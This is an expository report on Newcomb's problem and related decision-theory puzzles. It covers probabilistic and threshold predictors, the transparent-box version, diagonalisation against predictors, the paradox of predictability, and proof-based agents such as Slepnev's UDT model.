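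At α = 1 the predictor is supposed to be perfect, and it predicts one-boxing with probability p, the same probability with which the agent one-boxes. But the formula contains only this probability, not the action the agent then draws. If the prediction and the action are drawn independently, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The predictor would be wrong 18% of the time about an agent that one-boxes 90% of the time, and half the time about one that tosses a fair coin. It is perfect only in the sense that it predicts each action with the same probability that the agent takes it. The mismatches don't affect the results, because the agent's average reward doesn't depend on them and its best policy at α = 1 never randomises.

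Bell and colleagues observe that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action directly with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that is unpredictable to the environment. They point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent such a version. If the predictor is perfect, for example, one-boxing always pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays $1,000. The reward then depends only on the action, so the environment's rule no longer has to take the policy as an input.

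This is the same trick as leaving the contents of box 2 undecided until you have chosen, and it fails in the same way if an onlooker can see into the box. It also fails when the environment makes queries about situations that don't occur, as in the Tempting Button.

Bell and colleagues chose probability prediction because they consider it more realistic for AI. A program can at least act pseudorandomly, and someone who knows its source code can predict the probabilities of its actions. This is reasonable if the predictor has the code but not the seed. A predictor with both could run the program in advance and see what the agent will do.

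### Thresholds and continuity

A Being that knows the probability p that you will one-box still needs a rule for when to fill box 2. It could fill the box with probability p, or it could fill the box if p is greater than one half.

Under this rule, a policy with p above one half earns $1,000,000 plus (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, so you want p to be as low as possible without losing the million. At p = 0.6 you expect $1,000,400, at p = 0.51 you expect $1,000,490, and at p = 0.501 you expect $1,000,499. The expected payoff approaches $1,000,500 but never reaches it, because at p = 0.5 the box is empty and you expect only $500. Any policy with p above one half can be improved by moving p closer to one half, so there is no optimal policy.

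Bell and colleagues call an environment *continuous* if a small change in the policy makes only a small change in the chances of each next state and reward. In such an environment, the average reward is a continuous function of the policy. The set of possible policies is closed and bounded, and a continuous function on such a set has a maximum, so an optimal policy exists. Continuity also guarantees a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are best given that this policy is predicted. Without continuity, either kind of policy may fail to exist.

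An optimal policy can exist even when the payoff jumps. Nozick's Being leaves box 2 empty for anyone who lets a random event decide. If it applies this rule to every policy that one-boxes with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff jumps at p = 1, but always one-boxing is still clearly the best policy. The rule is harsh, though, because it also leaves the box empty for someone who one-boxes with probability 0.999999 and for a learning program that occasionally tries random actions.

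The missing optimum in the threshold example is also easy to restore. If the Being also fills the box when p is exactly one half, tossing a fair coin becomes optimal and earns an expected $1,000,500. Even under the original rule, p = 0.50001 comes within about a cent of that figure. A more practical difficulty is that both rules reward agents for only just passing the test.

Kovařík and colleagues show how this can affect cooperation. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each. If the robot defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. If she declines, neither gains anything. Suppose Alice pays $2,000 for a mixed-strategy simulation and learns that the robot cooperates with probability c. Her average gain from lending is then 20c − 100(1 − c) thousand dollars, which is negative only if c is below 5/6.

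Bob would therefore be too generous if he sent a robot that always cooperates. Alice won't walk out over a 1% risk, so he can send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and by the same reasoning he can go down to 5/6. But at that rate Alice's expected gain from lending is zero, so she can't recover the cost of the simulation. She has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. Pure-strategy simulation does better in the same game because it allows an equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts Bob blindly, Bob's robot sometimes defects, and both expect to gain.

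Alice, like the Being, can face a tie. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she breaks ties in Bob's favour, so his best rate is exactly 5/6. If she broke them against him, he could choose a rate slightly above 5/6, just as you would choose p slightly above one half.

Mixed-strategy simulation becomes useful if Alice has a safer way to lend. Suppose this safer loan gains her and the robot $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She then prefers full trust to the safer loan only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that rate, full trust gains her about $5,900 on average, which can pay for the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both sides profit, if simulating is cheap enough and the robot can't tell which loan she has chosen.

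A predictor with an exact threshold has to know the agent's exact probabilities, which may be infeasible to extract from its code. But Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor can always estimate them by running the program repeatedly and counting how often it takes each action. (Each run needs fresh random bits, or they will all return the same action.) They argue that an environment that uses such estimates responds continuously to the policy.

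Suppose the Being samples your policy three times and fills box 2 if at least two of the samples are "one-box". The probability of a full box is then 3p² − 2p³, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With any other fixed number of samples the formula is longer, but it is still a polynomial in p and has no jumps. An optimal policy therefore exists, though it isn't always to one-box for certain:

| Samples, with a majority needed to fill the box | Best probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff |
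|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
| 101 | about 0.70 | about $1,000,287 |
| Exact threshold at one half | none | approaches $1,000,500 |

With one sample, the Being fills the box with probability p, as in the version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, and you should always one-box. With 101 samples, you can two-box about 30% of the time and the Being will almost never find that most of the samples are two-boxing. As the number of samples grows, the best probability of one-boxing falls towards one half. So if the Being uses a majority rule, an optimal agent one-boxes less often the more accurately the Being measures its policy.

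## When the agent sees the result of the prediction

Nozick's onlooker could see into box 2 through its far side, but you could not. Suppose the near side is also transparent, so you can see whether the million is there before you choose. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces this transparent version of Newcomb's problem to *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). It uses the formulation in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), which differs from the obvious one in an important way.

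With closed boxes, the policy needed an action for only one history, (boxes). Now you choose after either (full) or (empty), and the policy needs an action for each, so there are four policies that never randomise.

### A rule that some agents make impossible

The naive rule carries over from the closed boxes: box 2 is full if and only if the agent will one-box. A full box then amounts to a prediction that the agent will one-box, and an empty box to a prediction that it will two-box. A prediction is a *consistent outcome* if the agent does what was predicted after seeing the resulting box. To find a policy's consistent outcomes, we look up whether it one-boxes on (full) and whether it two-boxes on (empty).

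| Policy | Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one-boxes, as predicted | one-boxes, against the prediction | one: $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | two-boxes, against the prediction | two-boxes, as predicted | one: $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | one-boxes, as predicted | two-boxes, as predicted | two: $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
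| One-box only if empty | two-boxes, against the prediction | one-boxes, against the prediction | none |

A perfect predictor has to fill the box for an agent that always one-boxes and leave it empty for an agent that always two-boxes, because doing the opposite would make its prediction false. Both agents ignore what they see, and they get what they would have got with closed boxes.

An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full makes either prediction true, so the rule does not determine whether it leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty makes either prediction false, so the Being cannot obey the rule with this agent. If the agent sees the million, it takes both boxes, and if it sees an empty box, it takes only that box and leaves with nothing. This report calls that agent's policy the *contrary policy*.

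The naive rule is an equation, not a definition of an environment. If x is what the agent sees, the rule requires that x = full exactly when π(x) = one-box. Because x appears on both sides, the equation can have one solution, several or none. With closed boxes, the agent sees the same thing whatever the Being does, so its action does not depend on x and there is always exactly one solution.

The naive rule breaks one of the four conditions that guarantee a single course of events, namely that the environment returns exactly one percept for every policy and history. The oracle still works, since it can report π(full) and π(empty) correctly for all four policies.

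Settling for a less accurate predictor doesn't help. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the contrary policy also falsifies the claim that the Being gets 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers right. Any prediction it shows this agent will be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant draw the conclusion that if you always do the opposite of what a predictor tells you, either it isn't accurate or it doesn't share its prediction with you. (Closed boxes are no protection if the agent can compute the prediction for itself.)

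### Asking about a full box or an empty one

MacDermott and colleagues represent such problems as diagrams in which arrows show what depends on what. Under the naive rule, one arrow runs from the action to the prediction, and because the agent sees the box, another runs back. They remove the loop by making the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of its action.

In *Good and Real*, the Being fills box 2 if and only if you *would* one-box on seeing it full. In the oracle model, this is the hypothetical query π(full). *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) use the same rule. The Being could instead query π(empty) and fill the box if and only if you would one-box on seeing it empty. Either way, the Being queries a single history, for which the policy has a single entry,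 so it always gets an answer and only one course of events is possible.

The Being can also ask both questions. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb’s Problem*, considers predictors that simulate the agent with one configuration of the boxes, with both, or with the second only if necessary. A Being that makes both queries might fill the box only if both answers are "one-box", or it might fill the box if at least one of them is. The four rules pay as follows:

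| Policy | Query (full) | Query (empty) | Both must be "one-box" | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

All four rules agree with the naive rule wherever it gives a single outcome, and differ only on the last two policies, where it gives two outcomes or none. The box can be full or empty in each of those two cases, so there are exactly four ways to complete the naive rule, all of which are in the table. The words "the Being predicts what you will do" give no reason to prefer one over another.

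The choice changes how you should act. Under the full-box query, you should one-box if you see the million. It doesn't matter what you would do with an empty box, because you will never see one. Under the empty-box query, the contrary policy is the best of the four. The Being finds that you would one-box on seeing an empty box, so it fills the box, and you take both. The policy involves being willing to walk away from $1,000 with an empty box in your hands, but you never have to do it. (The infra-Bayesian model recommends the best policy under the empty-box query but can fail under the full-box query.)

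The Being correctly predicted what this agent would do if it saw an empty box. The agent saw a full box instead and took both, so to someone watching, it seems to have fooled the Being.

Only one of the two possible answers to each query is ever tested, and it is tested every time it is given. With the full-box query, the answer "one-box" produces a full box, and everyone can see whether the agent then one-boxes. The answer "two-box" produces an empty box, so nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a full one. In Arbital's version, everyone who saw a full box from the predictor, Omega, one-boxed, while some people who saw an empty box were indignant. Arbital infers from Omega's success in the testable cases that these people were probably wrong about what they would have done.

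A clean track record is weaker evidence of a perfect predictor than it seems. A cautious predictor that filled the box only for the most obvious one-boxers would have an equally clean record, even though it wrongly left the box empty for many others. Even an infinitely long record would not expose this mistake here. Oracle access rules out both wrongly filling the box and wrongly leaving it empty, by definition.

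### Why evidential decision theory changes sides

Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing when the boxes are closed because one-boxing is evidence that the million is there. If you can already see the million, your choice gives you no further evidence about it, and taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues therefore find that evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing in this case, as causal decision theory does.

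Suppose the Being makes the full-box query and gets the right answer with probability p. Someone who would take both boxes whatever they saw has the same expected payoff as a two-boxer with closed boxes, which is $11,000 at p = 0.99. Someone who would one-box on seeing the million, and take the $1,000 otherwise, has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $990,010 at the same p. The second policy has the higher expected payoff for any p above about 0.50025.

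Before entering the room, a follower of either theory would therefore gladly sign a binding contract to one-box if they see a full box. Without the contract, they change their mind once they see the money, and the Being foresees this. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing because it evaluates the whole policy without first taking into account what the agent has seen. MacDermott and colleagues show that causal and evidential decision theory would also recommend one-boxing if they evaluated policies this way.

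One could defend two-boxers by blaming their losses on the lack of a contract rather than on their theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) examines a general form of this defence, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that the principle would affect several other disputes, including the argument that one-boxers end up richer, but he thinks it should be rejected. He thinks it resembles an earlier principle about mixed acts, in which an agent randomises among its options, and has similar problems.

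### Three ways to keep the naive rule

The hypothetical query replaces the naive rule. Anyone who keeps the naive rule has to handle both the policy that has two consistent outcomes and the policy that has none.

For the policy with two consistent predictions, the Being could choose either. Suppose you one-box only if the box is full, and the Being would rather keep its money. It leaves the box empty, and you take both boxes, as it predicted. A generous Being could have given you the million and been just as accurate. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a powerful predictor can control an agent in this way, by selecting which of the consistent possibilities to bring about. They add that the agent chose its pattern of responses and can choose one that benefits it. Here, if you always one-box, the Being has to fill the box, because no other outcome is consistent. An agent that doesn't know whether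 the Being is generous does better to commit to one-boxing even when it sees an empty box.

This gives the Being's preferences an influence that they did not have in the original problem, and the rule still has no solution for the contrary policy. MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham rules out such policies by stipulation. The rule then has at least one solution for every remaining agent. But the contrary policy is an ordinary function from what the agent sees to what it does, and a programmer could write it in one line. If it is banned, the predictor is perfect only for agents whose policies allow a correct prediction. The ban also removes the policy that earns the most under the empty-box query.

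Another approach is to argue that rational agents would rule out contrary behaviour themselves. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) develops this idea for games. In one example, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. The usual analysis is that Mary would betray Peter, so he doesn't trust her.

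Now suppose that both players foresee the outcome of the game perfectly. If Peter foresaw that he would trust Mary and she would betray him, he would not trust her, and the prediction would be false. Fourny and colleagues therefore rule out this outcome as impossible. If Peter trusts Mary, the only outcome left is that she cooperates, so he trusts her and she cooperates.

Fourny and colleagues prove that their procedure leaves exactly one outcome in every finite two-player game with no chance moves, no hidden information and no ties in either player's preferences. This result depends on what the players believe. Once Peter has trusted her, Mary has to regard betrayal as impossible because it would contradict his foresight. If she reasons instead that he has already made his move and she can now take the 2, the theory does not apply to her. The oracle model allows an agent to have a policy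 of taking the 2 in this situation.

The third way is to let the Being randomise. Suppose it fills the box with probability q, and require only that q equal the overall probability that the agent one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability a on seeing a full box and b on seeing an empty one, then

q = qa + (1 − q)b, which gives q = b / (1 − a + b).

Every policy now has a solution. If the agent always one-boxes, a = b = 1 and q = 1, and if it always two-boxes, a = b = 0 and q = 0. For the contrary policy, a = 0 and b = 1, so q = 1/2 and the Being should fill the box half the time. The agent then one-boxes half the time, as often as the Being predicts it will.

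Yet every prediction is wrong. Whenever the box is full, the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Whenever the box is empty, it one-boxes and leaves with $0. Its average payoff is $500,500, the same as for someone who tosses a fair coin in front of closed boxes, but it only ever receives the two payoffs that would be impossible if the Being predicted its actions perfectly. The Being matches the agent's rate of one-boxing, so matching that rate isn't enough to make a predictor perfect. With closed boxes, a predictor that matches only the rate can be wrong some of the time about an agent that randomises, but once the agent can see the prediction, such a predictor can be wrong every time, even if the agent doesn't randomise at all.

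Randomising also gives the Being more than the two consistent choices it previously had in the other difficult case, where the agent one-boxes only if it sees a full box. Here a = 1 and b = 0, so the equation reduces to q = q, which holds for any probability.

### What the prediction has to be right about

The naive rule requires only that the displayed prediction match the one action the agent takes, while an oracle must be right about every history. An oracle is always possible, though, because it doesn't restrict what the environment may show the agent. The naive rule limits the environment to showing predictions that the agent would fulfill, and the contrary agent would not act as predicted whatever the box contained.

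Fourny and colleagues explain the disagreement over the closed boxes as a disagreement about whether the prediction must also be right about the alternatives you consider and reject. Two-boxers assume that a correct prediction would have been wrong if they had chosen differently, while one-boxers assume that it would still have been correct. When the boxes are closed, nothing you see contradicts either view.

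One-boxers assume that the prediction would have been correct whichever choice you made, which is awkward when the boxes are transparent. If you are looking at $1 million and considering taking both boxes, the assumption implies that the box would have been empty had you taken both, but you can see that it's full. Taken literally, the assumption means that anyone who sees a full box in front of a perfect predictor is certain to one-box and has nothing left to decide. Evidential decision theory can't evaluate two-boxing here either, since it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. Arbital avoids the difficulty by stipulating that Omega could be wrong next time.

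A perfect predictor poses no such difficulty with the full-box query. You are choosing the entry π(full), which the Being reads before it fills the box. If that entry is "two-box", the Being leaves the box empty, so the history (full) never happens and appears only in the Being's query. Considering two-boxing then means considering being an agent that never sees the million, so no money has to vanish in front of you. A causal decision theorist can still object that you *have* seen the million, and that a rational choice should hold fixed what you know. The oracle model makes both comparisons precise, but it doesn't determine which one you should make.

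It also limits what you can learn from the box. Arbital describes a way to use Omega as a fortune-teller, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. Suppose you have until the evening to choose, and you resolve to one-box on a full box if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day. If you find a full box in the morning, Omega has predicted that you will one-box, so the S&P 500 should rise, and you could make more than the million by betting on it.

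Oracle access to your policy would not be enough to produce this forecast. Your policy has one entry for a full box followed by a rise in the share price and another for a full box followed by a fall. The oracle gives both entries correctly, but it doesn't indicate which case will occur. To predict your choice, the environment also has to predict how the market will move, and that prediction has to come from the environment's own rule.

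## When the agent can predict the predictor

An agent that can calculate the prediction can know it even though the boxes are closed. Suppose the predictor is a computer program and you have a copy. You can run the copy on a description of yourself and see the prediction before you choose. Your action then depends on the prediction, which itself depends on your policy, so there may be no consistent outcome, or more than one.

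### The diagonal argument

Let P be any program that takes an agent's source code and returns "one-box" or "two-box". Someone who has P can build the following agent, D:

1. D obtains its own source code. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that programs can do this.)
2. D runs P on that code and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is "one-box", D takes both boxes. If the answer is "two-box", D takes only box 2.

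Whichever answer P gives about D is wrong. P can avoid error only by never answering, in which case D never chooses. A similar agent can be built for any other program, so no program that always answers can be right about every agent. This method, in which an agent finds out what a predictor says it will do and then does something else, is called *diagonalisation*.

Replacing P with an oracle doesn't help if D can query the oracle too. Let x be D's action in front of the boxes. A truthful oracle must return x, but D then does the opposite, so x = not-x, which has no solution. The contrary agent in front of transparent boxes had a complete policy that an oracle could report, whereas D has none because its action is undefined until the oracle answers.

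But D defeats only P. A second predictor could run P on D, reverse the answer, and be right about D every time. Someone could then build another agent to defeat the second predictor, and so on. Every program that always answers can be defeated by some agent, but it doesn't follow that a single agent can defeat every predictor.

### Two programs with each other's code

Two-way prediction can fail even if the agent isn't contrary. Suppose the Being predicts you by running your program, and your program starts by running the Being's. The Being then simulates you simulating the Being, which simulates you, and so on without end. The Being never finishes its prediction, so it never fills the box, even if you would have one-boxed whatever you found out.

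When the two sides also have opposed interests, no pair of correct predictions exists. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the second player predicts that the first will play heads, it plays tails. But if the first predicts that, it also plays tails, which contradicts the second player's prediction. The same problem arises for every pair of choices, because the losing player would have predicted the other's choice and switched.

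They quote the economist Ken Binmore on where the limit lies. A universal Turing machine, which can run any program from its description, can predict the opposing machines perfectly, but according to Binmore it can't also "participate in the action of the game" while predicting them. The Being in Newcomb's problem does participate, since it fills the box, but with one-way access its move has no effect on the action it has to predict.

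A halting oracle, which answers whether a given ordinary program ever stops, lets you avoid the endless simulation as long as only you have it. To predict an ordinary program, you write a modified version that stops if the original plays heads and otherwise runs forever, then ask the oracle whether it stops. If your opponent has the oracle too, your opponent is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle doesn't answer questions about programs that call it. A stronger oracle would, but the same problem returns if both players have the stronger one. This follows from Turing's theorem that oracle machines can't decide whether machines with the same oracle halt. Fallenstein and colleagues get around the problem with an oracle that answers some questions at random, which the next section describes.

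### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers were arguing about agents like D before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called people *contrapredictive* if they care more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they get. Suppose such a person knows everything the predictor knows about them and has time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied a correct prediction, the person could derive the prediction too and would choose something else, so the information implies either a false prediction or none.

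An agent that copies the predictor's reasoning and then does the opposite defeats it every time, while one that tosses a coin defeats it only some of the time. Scriven noted, however, that a person with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong at once if they all predict different choices. Newcomb's problem offers two options, so the agent can't defeat two predictors that disagree about what it will do.

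He also applied the argument to God, one of the candidates for Nozick's Being. He concluded that God can know what we will do only by keeping that knowledge from us or depriving us of the capacity to be contrapredictive.

David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument depends on an unstated premise, that the predictor and the "avoider" can both do enough calculation to finish, each given how much the other does. They called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it. Suppose, for example, that the only way to predict someone is to go through every step of their reasoning and then take one more. The predictor then needs more steps than the avoider, and the avoider needs more than the predictor, so they can't both finish. If the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and can't deliberately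 violate it. Otherwise, the predictor has to guess.

Lewis and Richardson accepted that for any predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but they argued that it doesn't follow that there is a single avoider no predictor can predict, as Scriven wanted. They also considered an avoider with no deadline, who waits until it has duplicated the prediction. But the predictor could also have no deadline, and then neither would ever stop unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. They denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

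Later versions eliminate the race. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers 2009), the predictor writes its prediction, 0 or 1, on a slip of paper at a fixed time. A device then reads the slip and outputs the other number. However fast the predictor calculates, it has to solve the equation P = not-P, which has no solution. Suppose everyone knows that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. Then everyone, including the predictor, knows that the device will output 1, but if the predictor wrote 1, the device would output 0.

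Rummens and Cuypers deny that determinism implies predictability by someone inside the universe. An observer outside the universe could still predict the device, because the device couldn't react to the observer's prediction. Takács disagrees, arguing that an omniscient predictor can't exist even in a Platonic sense.

Other philosophers ask why the predictor inside the universe fails, even though the universe's past state and laws determine what the device will do. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, denies that such a predictor could know the total state of the universe at any past time. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what the device does tomorrow can depend on distant events whose effects haven't reached the predictor today.

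In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst instead denies that the predictor could know the laws of nature. On the Humean view, these laws are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future. Dorst argues that if there is a counterpredictive device in the predictor's future, the predictor can't already know the laws.

All of these arguments require the avoider either to receive the prediction or to work it out. Closed boxes hide the prediction, and the avoider can't work it out by copying the oracle's method, because an oracle has none. Scriven made an exception of this kind for predictors whose skill nobody can explain, though he thought they would succeed only until someone explained it. So even a contrary agent can't diagonalise against the oracle model's predictor unless it has access to the oracle or to an equally good predictor.

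### Does Newcomb's problem assume a decidable halting problem?

Some people object that Newcomb's problem is incoherent because it assumes that the halting problem is decidable, meaning that a general method can determine whether any given program ever stops. A predictor that could tell what every possible agent would do, including whether it would ever choose, would provide such a method. To find out whether a program stops, you would ask the predictor about an agent that runs the program and then one-boxes. But Turing proved that no such method exists. Dorst points out that Turing's proof has the same structure as the paradox of predictability. Given a supposed halting tester, one builds a machine that stops exactly when the tester determines that it won't.

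One reply is that the Being has to predict only you. The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single method can determine for every program whether it halts, but many methods work for some programs. For example, an agent whose one-line program always one-boxes is easy to predict.

Another reply is to require agents to choose within some time limit. If an agent has an hour and a known amount of computing power, a sufficiently fast predictor can run the agent's program to the end before the agent enters the room. Requiring agents only to choose *eventually* isn't enough, because if P always answers, then D always chooses, and P is still wrong about D. The time limit helps because P can take longer than the limit, so D can't run P to the end.

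The predictor can also have a kind of computing power that the agent lacks. With a halting oracle, it can predict every agent that is an ordinary program, including those that never choose. Defenders of the objection answer that someone thinking about Newcomb's problem can always imagine a stronger agent, then a stronger predictor, and so on without end. But an agent that defeats the Being is not part of the problem Nozick posed. Everyone faces an environment that can compute more than they can, so the agent's situation is not strange.

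The objection is right about agents and predictors of equal strength that can query each other without limit. Slimepriestess (2022), in *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states*, describes an agent that works out what the predictor has done and takes only the opaque box if it expects that box to be empty. The agent hopes that its willingness to do this will cause the predictor to fill the box, so that it can take both. This is the contrary policy again, except that the agent calculates what is in the box instead of seeing it through a transparent one. A commenter argued that the post misunderstands Newcomb's setup.

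The Being can also discourage such tactics by filling the box only if it can predict that you will one-box. If you make your behaviour unpredictable to it, the box stays empty and you leave with at most $1,000. This gives you a reason to be predictable, much as Nozick's Being gives you a reason not to toss a coin.

### An agent that asks only what is provable

Two programs can sometimes work out each other's behaviour by proving things about each other's code instead of running it. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Slepnev (2011) uses this method to build an agent that one-boxes. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account. Slepnev shares credit for the basic idea with Vladimir Nesov.

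The whole world is a program, U, which calls the agent's program, A, twice. A returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing.

1. U puts $1,000 in box 1.
2. U calls A. If the result is 1, U puts $1,000,000 in box 2. Otherwise it leaves box 2 empty.
3. U calls A again. If the result is 1, U pays out box 2. Otherwise it pays out both boxes.

The first call is the prediction and the second is the action. Both calls run the same deterministic program, so they always agree.

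A has the source code of both programs, but it can't simply run U, because U would call A, which would run U again. *From halting oracles to modal logic* points out that a universe can run the agent, while the agent has to reason abstractly about the universe. A does this with a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It uses the halting oracle only to find out what S can prove. A program that searches through every proof in S for a given statement halts if and only if the statement is provable, so A can check provability by using the oracle to determine whether that program halts.

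An agent that reasons about its own code can be misled by conditionals that are true only because of what it chooses. In logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. If A in fact two-boxes, then "if A one-boxes, it gets nothing" is true, and so is every other statement of the form "if A one-boxes, then Q". Suppose S could prove that A doesn't one-box. S could then also prove that if A one-boxes, it gets nothing. A would therefore two-box and lose the million, which would make the conclusion of the first proof true.

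Slepnev's agent avoids the trap with the first of its three steps:

1. For each action, ask whether S proves that A does not take it. If so, take that action immediately.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If there is no such proof for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. Assume S is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. If S proved that A doesn't one-box, A would one-box, and S would have proved something false. So S can't prove that A doesn't one-box, and by the same reasoning it can't prove that A doesn't two-box. A never has to carry out step 1, but including it in the program keeps S from ruling out either action.

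In step 2, S can prove the payoffs from the code of U alone. If A returns 1, both calls return 1, box 2 is full, and U pays $1,000,000. If A returns 2, box 2 is empty and U pays $1,000. S can't prove any other payoffs. If it could also prove that one-boxing pays $42, for example, it would have proved that A doesn't one-box, because one-boxing can't pay both amounts. A then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes.

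D uses diagonalisation to defeat a predictor, while Slepnev's agent uses it against proofs about itself, so that it can compare its options properly. The agent is still predictable, since anyone who assumes that S is sound can follow the argument above and conclude that the agent one-boxes. S can't prove this itself, and in particular it can't prove that the payoffs found in step 2 are the only provable ones.

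The agent still one-boxes when the world program is written differently from U and the predictor isn't an obvious copy of A, as long as S can prove that the program is equivalent to U. The same proof works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs. But commenters on the post admitted that they had no good account of games where the players' payoffs differ, or of a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can compute more than the predictor.

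### Agent simulates predictor

This last problem, *agent simulates predictor*, comes from Gary Drescher. Suppose the Being can run a thousand steps of computation and you can run a billion. You each have the other's code. The Being can't run your program to the end, but you can run its program and find out what is in box 2.

You simulate the Being and take both boxes whatever you find, expecting $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it's empty. The Being can't follow all your calculations, but it can see from your code that you will do this, so it leaves the box empty and you get $1,000. A simpler agent that couldn't simulate the Being and always one-boxed would get $1,000,000.

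Your extra computing power has in effect made the boxes transparent, and you respond to their contents as causal and evidential decision theorists would. This isn't diagonalisation, because the prediction is correct. Treating the simulation as a mere calculation doesn't help either, because once you know the result, ignoring it seems irrational.

The ability to simulate an opponent hurts the stronger player in a similar way in a number game that Slepnev devised. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the game, quoting a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. A human who knows this can write 9, and the agent's best reply is then 1. Writing 9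 would be much riskier against an opponent that couldn't simulate the human.

The choice of formal system matters as well as computing power. Suppose you and the Being both decide by searching for proofs. You look first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and you take the first action for which you find one. The Being fills box 2 only if it finds a proof that you one-box. The available formal systems are Peano arithmetic and ZFC, a stronger set of axioms for set theory that can prove Peano arithmetic is sound.

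| The Being searches | You search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to some large length | you one-box and get $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to some large length | all proofs in Peano arithmetic | you two-box and get $1,000 |

In the first case, your system can prove that the Being's proofs are trustworthy. Your search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can trace its steps and prove what you do. You can therefore prove that the Being fills the box if and only if you one-box, so you one-box.

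In the second case, the Being's search is finite, so you can trace it and prove what is in the box. Two-boxing then gets you $1,000 more than one-boxing. The Being can prove that you will reason like this, so it leaves the box empty. You end up with $1,000, while the agent in the first row gets the million. One could still argue that you are right to two-box, because you have so little reason to trust the predictor. Peano arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is sound, so you have no proof that the Being predicts correctly.

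One remedy is to treat the simulation's result as an observation, like the sight of a transparent box, and to choose a policy for both possible results before looking. Under the full-box query, a policy of one-boxing on a full box then earns the million. Another remedy is to commit to one-boxing before you finish thinking. The Being can then follow your reasoning up to that point, and what you calculate afterwards doesn't matter.

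### How reliable can a weaker predictor be?

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, and Abram Demski disagreed in an online discussion about whether the "agent simulates predictor" problem is coherent for agents that learn. They agreed that learning theory handles a perfect predictor well, since the agent learns that one-boxing earns more. They also considered a weak predictor that starts with a fixed guess and improves only by watching the agent over many rounds. They agreed that an agent that cares mostly about the first round should two-box against this predictor, because the agent can't change the initial guess.

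Demski's worry was about a weak predictor that is already good in the first round. Suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and time to think before they start. The predictor could learn from similar but smaller problems to expect that this kind of agent will two-box. The agent would then lose money in the first round, no matter how much it cared about later ones. It could also lose money in the last round, when it has no future rewards to protect by one-boxing. And if both can foresee which round is last, the incentive to one-box may also disappear in earlier rounds.

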